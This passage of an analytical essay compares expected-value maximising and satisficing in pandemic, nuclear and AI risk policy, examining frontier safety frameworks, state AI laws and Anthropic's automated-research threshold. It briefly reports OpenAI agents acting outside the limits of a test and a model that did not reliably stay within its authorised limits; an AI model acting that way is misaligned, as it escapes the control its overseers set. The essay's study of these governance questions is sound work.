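If Healy and Malhotra's explanation is right, politicians will underspend even when they know the risk, whereas a satisficer might spend more if convinced that their standard was too low. But Healy and Malhotra's evidence comes from floods, storms and similar disasters, where relief goes to particular places that researchers can compare with others, so it may not fully apply to pandemics. In 2020 the US government spent trillions of dollars on relief and the president still lost, although one election with so many other issues can't show whether voters reward pandemic relief.

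### The case for spending less

Opponents of higher spending could argue that the estimates are too uncertain to act on. REPPARE, a research group that questions the international pandemic agenda, has argued that better testing explains part of the apparent rise in outbreaks. *Closing the Deal*, a REPPARE article urging the G20 to return its public health policy to "evidence and reality", appeared through the Brownstone Institute, which campaigned against Covid-19 restrictions. But the point about testing is reasonable. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of how often epidemics arrive depends on a count of the years with a detectable epidemic, seven out of 20, and better detection could have raised that count.

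However, uncertainty about the probability is not enough to justify present spending. The vaccine programme would cost at most about $185 billion in present value, even if governments paid $5 billion a year for ever. Its net gain would be more than $500 billion, so its benefits could fall by roughly 70% before the costs exceeded them, excluding what governments would spend during the pandemic itself.

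A more serious objection is that the projects might not work. Emergent had a federal contract to keep a factory in Baltimore ready to make pandemic vaccines. When the government needed it in 2021, workers contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and regulators halted production. The 2019 index that ranked Britain highly put the United States first in the world for health security, but the country then had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates of any rich nation.

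The Pandemic Fund's reported results are mostly activities, such as training more than 140,000 health workers. It has some evidence that countries are responding faster. Of 31 outbreaks its projects tracked, 52% met its targets for detection, notification and response, compared with 14% in its previous report. Nobody yet knows how much this reduces the chance of a pandemic.

A maximiser might also have better uses for the money. If an extra $15 billion a year cut pandemic deaths by 10%, it would save between 24,000 and 72,000 lives a year on the two teams' figures, at roughly $200,000 to $600,000 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that some malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000. Preventing a pandemic also avoids enormous economic damage, and malaria programmes could not save unlimited lives at that price, but a government that wanted to save as many lives as possible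 could reasonably fund them first. Donors are not currently moving money from preparedness to malaria programmes, since the projected cuts apply to health aid as a whole.

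## Could these institutions be maximising expected value without saying so?

Few of the officials in these cases multiplied a probability by a loss before deciding. They may still have made the choices that maximise expected value, much as a cyclist stays upright without solving equations. Milton Friedman judged theories of choice by their predictions, so for him that would be enough to treat the officials as maximisers. The best argument for treating the institutions this way starts from how bad the disasters are.

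### When the loss is large enough

An institution that maximises expected value will spend a lot to reduce even a small chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster. How much it will spend depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a yearly chance of 1%, so it contributes 10 expected deaths a year. If disasters ten times as deadly are 20 times rarer, they contribute 5, the next size up contributes 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If they are only ten times rarer, each size contributes another 10, and the total grows with every size the analyst adds. If they are five times rarer, each size contributes twice as much as the last, so most of the expected harm comes from disasters nobody has ever seen.

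Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become rare this slowly, as they do in all three examples. On a bell curve they become rare much faster, and the chance of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average is only 0.13% (Conte and Kelly, 2021).

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a probability distribution can fatten its tails. Suppose future living standards follow a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. People can estimate the width from past observations, but no finite number of observations rules out a much wider curve. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution that looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails.

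Weitzman then asked how much people should give up now to be sure of having one extra unit of consumption in the future:

value now of one sure future unit = β × the average of C^(−η)

Here C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, β discounts the future, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra unit rises as people become poorer. If η is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. In Weitzman's model, this value rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, so its average is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. It concerns the value of one extra unit rather than the total expected loss, but both can grow without limit for similar reasons.

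Weitzman did not think people should pay an infinite amount. He set a floor under consumption by treating the end of civilisation like the death of a person, so the amount they should pay depends on how much they would give up to avoid that death. Someone with a value of 100 on Weitzman's scale would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. He thought 100 was roughly right for an individual and presumably much too low for civilisation. With a value of 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With 100, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which number to use, and Weitzman admitted that the analysis can become "distressingly dependent" on it.

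Weitzman counted pandemics and nuclear proliferation among a handful of dangers whose worst cases might compare with that of climate change. A defender of Sandia's engineers could therefore describe their refusal to rely on accident statistics as good expected-value reasoning. He also thought his theorem might explain why people fear vague risks more than well-measured ones, without assuming that they dislike vagueness for its own sake.

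William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem leads to implausible conclusions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Nordhaus preferred to treat the collapse of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also showed that a fat tail produces the result only if the tail is very fat or aversion to risk is very strong.

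He also objected that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their existence shouldn't affect how much a government spends on stopping smaller ones. He suggested a practical check, using a building code that bans houses within 100 metres of a fault because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. Officials could repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake expected in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. They can safely ignore the tail if the distance barely changes, but not if it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000. British planners could have checked their own cut-off this way, by seeing whether scenarios rarer than one in 100,000 a year would have changed the plan.

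Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, found some of the criticism unconvincing. He showed that similar results can hold for choices between policies if no policy completely removes the risk of catastrophe. But he accepted the objection about infinitely bad outcomes, because other reasonable ways of valuing consumption give finite answers even with fat tails. Weitzman (2011) told his critics he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

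The basic ideas alone make extreme caution compatible with maximising expected value. They fit the institutions' record less well, because following them would also have meant far more pandemic preparation than any government paid for. British planners dropped the least likely scenarios from the list, which a maximiser worried about fat tails would have been especially reluctant to do.

### Standards as shortcuts

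The planners might reply that calculation takes time and skilled staff, so a maximiser who accounts for this will sometimes do better with a fixed standard. Stefánsson makes this point about the common practice in law and policy of ignoring risks below some minimum probability. A perfectly rational and informed agent would not need such a cut-off, but it might save real officials a lot of deliberation.

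Suppose an office has to protect against many hazards, each with the same four levels of protection as before, and knows that most of them have a yearly chance between 0.6% and 6%. Level 3 has the lowest expected total cost for all of these, so the office could buy level 3 every time. For a hazard with a chance of only 0.1%, this would be too much protection, and the expected total would be 21 instead of 9. But if a proper study of each hazard costs 15, the study costs more than the 12 it would save even in that case.

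A fixed standard also limits what biased staff can do. Without one, an official who wants to save money could justify stopping at level 2 by reporting a 1% chance as 0.4%, and nobody could easily prove the report wrong because the event is rare. The American nuclear programme faced this danger, since the service that would use a weapon chaired the groups reviewing its safety. An expected-value maximiser in Walske's position might well have preferred a flat limit to asking those groups to weigh costs and benefits.

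Cut-offs also have a weakness, because risks too small to count separately can add up. In Stefánsson's example, a regulator approves many chemicals one at a time, each with a negligible risk, and ends up allowing a total risk that is not negligible. If planners leave out a hundred unrelated disasters, each with a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is about one in 1,000 a year.

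This defence explains why an official might apply a standard without calculating expected value, but not why nobody does the calculation when setting or reviewing the standard. An institution that maximises expected value and saves money by not analysing every warhead can easily afford to analyse the limit that applies to all of them once a decade. Walske's unchanged limits may have been about right throughout, but without a calculation nobody had much reason to think so.

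### The price in a safety limit

Someone who still wants to call these institutions maximisers can point out that every safety limit implies a price. When a regulator demands one safeguard and declines the next, it behaves as if it valued harm somewhere between two figures:

cost of the last safeguard bought ÷ expected harm it prevents < price < cost of the next one ÷ expected harm it would prevent

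Almost any single decision maximises expected value if one puts the right price on the harm at stake, unless another option was better in every circumstance. Testing whether an institution maximises expected value therefore requires comparing several of its decisions to see whether the same price justifies them all.

In the four-level example, a maximiser who takes the losses at face value stops at level 2 only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5% (15 in extra cost ÷ 3,000 in losses avoided), and goes on to level 4 only if it is above about 6.7% (60 ÷ 900). Suppose an institution faces two hazards, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and buys level 2 for the first and level 4 for the second. If it is maximising expected value, it must weight each unit of loss from the first hazard at less than 0.5 and each unit from the second at more than about 6.7, at least 13 times as much. It could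 have prevented more harm for the same money by moving some from the second hazard to the first.

Real safety spending differs by much more than that. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of measures that reduce the chance of early death in the United States, and adjusted them so that the results were comparable. The 587 measures ranged from those that saved more than they cost to those that cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. Tengs and colleagues reported these medians:

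| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| All measures | $42,000 |
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |

The median toxin control cost about 58 times as much per year of life saved as the median injury measure and almost 150 times as much as the median medical one. Tengs later studied the annual costs and benefits of 185 measures with John Graham and a team at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. According to NCPA, a think tank that promoted private alternatives to regulation, their examples included controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. The controls cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved.

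These figures somewhat overstate the inconsistency. The researchers counted any strategy that would reduce the risk of death, even if nobody had adopted it, so some of the most expensive ones may be proposals that officials had rightly rejected. Patients and insurers pay for much medical care, while factory owners pay for filters, so no single official was choosing between them. People may also want more protection from a chemical someone else puts in their water than from a risk they choose to take.

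But such preferences probably don't explain a 58-fold gap. The size of the disaster doesn't explain it either, because emissions from a phosphorus plant threaten only a few people at a time. Saying that each agency maximises with its own price just describes agencies spending different amounts, and it gives up the claim that the government as a whole is maximising anything.

The study did not cover nuclear weapons or pandemics as such, and estimates for them are too poor to make a similar table. The closest case is the American stockpile, where the choices officials made between anthrax vaccine and masks could be consistent only if they thought a large anthrax attack was much more likely than the public evidence suggested.

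### Good enough as a rule of its own

Some researchers would reply that satisficing is the rational way to choose under deep uncertainty, and that an institution makes a mistake if it looks for the best option using a guessed probability.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making around 2000. In traditional scenario planning, people write two or three stories about the future. RAND's analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or thousands by varying every uncertain assumption within a plausible range. They test each policy in all of these futures and use an algorithm to identify the conditions under which the policy fails. Then they search for futures they have missed, improve the policies and repeat. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, the aim is to show decision-makers the main trade-offs, and Lempert's team does not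 claim that the method finds the best strategy.

In the climate study that used 1,611 sets of assumptions, the analysts found that a carbon tax with a technology subsidy did better than the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. They did not decide whether the subsidy was needed, but a government could act on their finding without agreeing on either probability.

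The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option stops being good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso recommend choosing the option that can survive the largest error. In the four-level example, suppose an institution wants its expected total, including the cost of protection, to stay at or below a set figure. Each level meets that standard up to a certain chance of disaster:

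| Level | Passes a standard of 50 up to | Passes a standard of 100 up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 4 | never | 20% |

With a standard of 50, the institution buys level 3, which would still meet the standard if the true chance were 3%, three times the estimate of 1%. With a standard of 100, it buys level 4. The looser standard leads to more protection because it allows for the higher cost of level 4. A maximiser who trusted the 1% estimate would buy level 3 under either standard.

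This approach is attractive because a policy that looks best on one guess can be disastrous on another that the evidence doesn't exclude. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, would instead stick with expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values".

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties for robust satisficing. One is that probabilities may return unnoticed. To say that a policy does well in more futures than its rival, somebody has to count them, and counting gives every future the same weight:

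share of futures in which a is good enough = Σ (1/N) × u(a, s), adding over all N futures

Here u is 1 if the outcome is good enough and 0 if it isn't. This is an expected-value calculation in which every future is equally likely and only passing or failing matters. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out the equivalence for their own measure of robustness in 1972. Weighing different probabilities instead of different futures doesn't obviously avoid this equivalence. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.1% and 1% seems committed to their average, 0.55%, and could use it to maximise expected value.

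Mogensen and Thorstad offer an answer for the version that weighs probabilities. If the evidence is poor enough, the right opinion may be a whole range that includes both estimates, rather than a single correct figure. The weights then measure how much of the range supports a policy, without treating any point in it as more likely to be true than another. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as though there were a correct figure to find. The answer fails when analysts count futures directly, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

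A second difficulty is that wanting a robust policy is no reason to satisfice, or settle for one that is good enough. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments, which is robust without satisficing. Simon's reason for satisficing was to save the effort of searching, which no longer applies once an analyst has the options side by side. A careless satisficer might even accept a climate policy that is worse than another available policy in every future.

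Mogensen and Thorstad avoid that result by treating a good-enough outcome as a minimum and letting officials choose on other grounds among the policies that meet it. They defend satisficing with an analogy to voting, in which each plausible probability assignment counts as one voter. If 60% of voters favour a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone, the combination wins. If officials then split the combination into one version with a large subsidy and another with a small subsidy, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with the same 40% as before. If voters instead approve every option they rate as good enough, both versions of the combination keep the 60%. This matters because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

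The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RAND's analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, which depends on what other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard also suits catastrophes better, since a planet that becomes uninhabitable is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. But they concede that other voting systems might do just as well without any standard of "good enough", which they regard as the strongest obstacle to defending the rule. The methods are also too new to have a record of success on long-term policy.

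Apart from the work at Sandia, these institutions mostly satisficed without testing what would happen if their assumptions were wrong, which is the point of robust satisficing. British pandemic planners, for example, had a standard but tested it against only one kind of influenza.

### Whether a catastrophe permits an exception

Stefánsson considers whether catastrophic risk might justify abandoning expected value, and thinks the answer may depend on how much people know. When they know the probabilities, as with asteroids, the usual theory should apply, though many find some of its consequences hard to accept. For example, it implies that some risk of human extinction is small enough to be worth taking for a 0.1% increase in the world's income. He points out that people accept something similar when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

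For an institution that maximises expected value, cutting the chance of a disaster from 1% to zero is also worth exactly as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%. An institution that would pay far more for the first cut is not maximising expected value. David Mathews seems to have reasoned this way in 1976, when he argued that any chance of a swine flu pandemic above zero required the government to act.

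Stefánsson describes more cautious rules for cases where people know only that a probability lies within some range. One rule selects the option with the best expected result at the least favourable probability in the range. In the four-level example, if the chance could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, this rule selects level 4, because level 4 has the lowest expected total at 10%. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such a rule makes the choice depend entirely on the most extreme estimate. Officials could also postpone the decision or pay to keep their options open. If they know only that a catastrophe is possible, they might fall back on avoiding the worst case. Stefánsson puts the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence in this category.

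He mostly leaves open whether any of these departures is justified. But he cites a proof by Martin Peterson that special aversion to outcomes below a fixed threshold violates principles even weaker than those behind expected value. Officials who treat catastrophes as a separate category therefore need a reason beyond how bad catastrophes are.

### What choices leave open

A maximiser buys the next safeguard when

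extra cost < probability of disaster × price of harm × harm prevented if disaster strikes

An expected-value calculation uses only the product of a harm's probability and the value assigned to it. An official who thinks the chance is 1% and values the harm at 1 therefore makes the same choices as one who thinks it is 0.1% and values the harm at 10. Historians can't tell the two apart from their purchases for that hazard, however many they collect, without a probability that somebody wrote down before the decision. For the same reason, choices alone can't distinguish an institution that counts the futures in which a policy is good enough from one that thinks all futures are equally likely and cares only whether the policy is good enough.

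Comparing some of an institution's choices can be more informative. If it considers two hazards equally likely but pays much more to prevent the same harm from one than from the other, that is evidence against maximising. So is switching between two options when a third, which it doesn't choose, becomes available. Suppose an office compares protection that costs 20, with a total cost of 140 in a disaster, and protection that costs 70, with a total cost of 80 in a disaster. Under minimax regret it buys the second, whose largest regret is 50, compared with 60 for the first. If doing nothing becomes an option, with a total cost of 240 in a disaster, the second option's largest regret rises to 70 and the office switches to the first. A maximiser would not switch unless its estimates had changed.

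Written reasons can also show that a decision wasn't made by maximising expected value. Cooper told Ford that the probability was unknown, so he wasn't using one in July 1976, even though an economist can work out afterwards what probability would have justified continuing with the swine flu programme.

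## Which decision rule do today's AI safety rules follow?

AI developers publish their safety standards in advance, in documents called frontier safety frameworks, whereas historians had to piece together the standards for warheads and vaccines from memoranda and interviews. In its framework, a company names capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability in a model, and the safeguards it will use once a model reaches them. Outsiders can therefore check whether the company followed its own rule, and what it did when the rule became inconvenient.

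### Thresholds and safeguards

The basic design is easiest to see in an older framework, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests new models for abilities such as helping people build biological weapons. The policy allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but had the required safeguards. This is satisficing, because a model either qualified or did not, and nobody had to weigh the good it might do against the harm.

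The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Developer | Dangers covered | Standard for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
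| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | A safety case shows that risks are at "manageable levels" | Internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model with "High" ability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to detect when a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. Its staff then write a safety case, a structured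 argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

None of the three companies gives a maximum probability of harm, so one executive could read "sufficiently minimize" as a yearly risk of one in 1,000 and another as one in a million, and both would be following the framework. Sandia's engineers knew that Walske's limit was one in a million, although they could not measure whether a warhead met it.

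### Putting a number on acceptable risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

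Stelling and colleagues think a company should state the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate, then derive its thresholds and safeguards from that. Suppose a company will accept a one-in-10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack. If ten groups a year try to use the model this way, and one in ten would succeed with its full help, the safeguards can fail at most once in 10,000 attempts. Testers could show this with 95% confidence if they made about 30,000 attempts and all failed. Automated testing might make that practical, provided the attempts resembled those of real attackers.

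But the number of groups and their chance of success are guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that probabilistic risk assessment works best when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. They can do this for a reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI system that people use in countless ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes how to decide which risks are acceptable among the field's unsolved problems. A precise limit could therefore give false confidence, much as Drell's panel feared for warheads.

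The low scores also need some caution, because Stelling's co-author Siméon Campos had led the work that proposed the benchmark, and the team graded what companies had written rather than what they did. A more telling finding is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, so they have not set themselves a standard to meet on those steps.

### Bringing rivals into the calculation

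According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

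Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

The change opens the way to judging models by marginal risk, which compares the danger from releasing a model with a baseline, such as the danger already present from rivals' models:

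marginal risk = risk if the company releases its model − risk if it does not

An expected-value maximiser would want this comparison, since only the difference between the two options can affect the choice. A satisficer with an absolute limit, like Anthropic's in 2025, would ignore rivals. Even strict worst-case avoidance might give a company no reason to hold back if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, because the same catastrophe is then possible whatever the company does.

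The difficulty is that each release can raise the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1%, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each company could truthfully call its contribution small, but together they would double the risk to 2%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. Anyone trying to optimise expected outcomes would also have to estimate whether releasing a model would push rivals to release theirs sooner.

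Anthropic has put some limits on the argument. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

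Anthropic's stated aim is to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is less demanding than maximising expected value, and a company that releases a model as soon as its benefits exceed its harms is satisficing. Suppose releasing a model today would bring benefits worth 100 and expected harm of 40, while waiting three months for better safeguards would bring benefits of 90 and harm of 10. Releasing today would have a net benefit of 60 and waiting would have one of 80, so both options meet Anthropic's aim, but a maximiser would wait.

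Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does much of its weighing in words rather than numbers. Its section headings describe the expected harm from known misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as "low", and some more serious forms as "very unlikely". A reader cannot multiply these judgements of probability and harm, or use them to tell how much a new safeguard would have to achieve to justify its cost.

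### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are "acceptable". They must define and justify levels of risk and allow a safety margin. This is satisficing, and each company proposes its own aspiration level and explains it to regulators. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on its meaning.

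California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability and does not forbid companies to release a dangerous model. The definition also puts 51 deaths in the same category as 50 million, whereas an expected-value maximiser would weight each outcome by its size.

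The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in a separate compliance document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls that document weaker than the company's main policy and says it contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company.

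New York's legislature came closer to expected-value reasoning. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. American judges sometimes decide whether a risk was unreasonable by multiplying the probability of the accident by the loss and asking whether a precaution would have cost less. But the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

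Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests and installed its safeguards, which is valuable when the system relies on companies meeting standards they wrote themselves. But if a standard requires only that risks be "acceptable" or "manageable", an auditor has little basis for telling a company that it has accepted too much risk.

### Anthropic reaches a threshold

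The best recent test of a company's standard concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

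On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. In July it changed the definition again, so that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed steady. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect self-reinforcing AI improvement but had found this hard to define.

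In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that by November one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought the threshold had probably been crossed.

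A maximiser would take almost the same precautions at 1.97 as at 2. A satisficer could reasonably treat the two differently, but then the decision depends heavily on who does the measuring. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports, so people with a stake in releasing models also judge whether the models are safe enough. The military services that chaired reviews of their own warheads had a similar conflict of interest. Outside review helps, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued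 that the details could help other developers speed up.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and still did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate notice on the company's news or policy pages. Securities law requires companies selling shares to disclose important risks to investors, so the law may have prompted the announcement as much as the safety policy did.

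The 2023 pledge required Anthropic to stop if the safeguards for its next level were not ready. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to record and monitor all critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research and submit its risk reports to outside review. It treats stronger measures, such as security that could withstand well-resourced attackers and dishonest senior employees, as recommendations for the industry. It also promises to delay a highly capable model while it leads, but this promise is unlikely to apply often because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

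Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

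This is evidence against simple satisficing, because Anthropic took costly precautions that its written standard did not require. But Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and adopted one of 14 days. Competition could explain the gap, because a legal requirement would also slow Anthropic's rivals. A maximiser might choose the shorter wait for the same reason, if waiting alone improved the world's safety less than waiting with rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He did not estimate there how much risk a slower pace would remove.

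### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI's pauses in training followed incidents. In August 2026, after its AI agents acted outside the limits of a test, the company announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported in September that, after further incidents, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

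Simon would have expected this burst of effort after a failure. A maximiser might also have paused, but it would have re-estimated the risk, and OpenAI published no probability before or after. It also gave no measurable condition for ending the September pause. The word "confident" leaves the decision to the company, so outsiders could not tell from a restart whether OpenAI had met its standard or lowered it.

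The shelved release is better evidence of a binding standard. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release an upgraded model in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company gave up a product at a time of intense competition. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had set a pass mark before the tests or judged the results too worrying after seeing them. The decision also cost the company less than withdrawing its main model would have, since customers could keep using the existing version.

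### Adapting or slipping?

A company should sometimes relax its rules as it learns, and Anthropic has published reasons for many of its changes. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first put one of its security standards into effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that standard had to stop. It said so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk. Each reason is plausible on its own.

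Taken together, though, these changes made the rules easier to meet at about the time they would have become burdensome. Simon predicted this for standards that people struggle to reach. His theory also fits changes in the other direction. Anthropic finished a project on finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months before its January 2027 target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. After launching a set of security research projects in the spring, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work itself. It also tightened some rules, giving its trust the power to demand outside reviews.

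The February 2026 rewrite is harder to see as a response to evidence about danger. Anthropic was finding it more difficult to rule out dangerous abilities, which should have made it more cautious, yet it dropped the pledge, citing what rivals might do. An expected-value maximiser could accept that reasoning if a lone pause would achieve little or make matters worse. Whether it would depends on how far ahead the company is, how long it would stop and whether others would follow. The policy gives no estimates of these, so the same argument would justify dropping the pledge even if a pause would have done a great deal of good.

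Bargaining explains part of this record. The companies' rules leave most decisions to company leaders, and the strictest legal standard, New York's ban on unreasonable risks, was dropped during negotiations. Bargaining explains the shelved release and Anthropic's delay less well, unless pressure from staff, regulators or investors made caution worthwhile. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If the company publishes its criteria beforehand, outsiders can check whether it keeps to them once the next model is ready to train.

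## Which decision rule suits the governance of AI risk?

A company can keep to its published criteria and still follow a poor rule. Some critics of the industry want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems whatever their benefits, which comes close to worst-case avoidance. Many safety specialists would rather set limits on risk and make developers show that they meet those limits. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking, and their answers range from a few percent to 97%.

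### Red lines and bans

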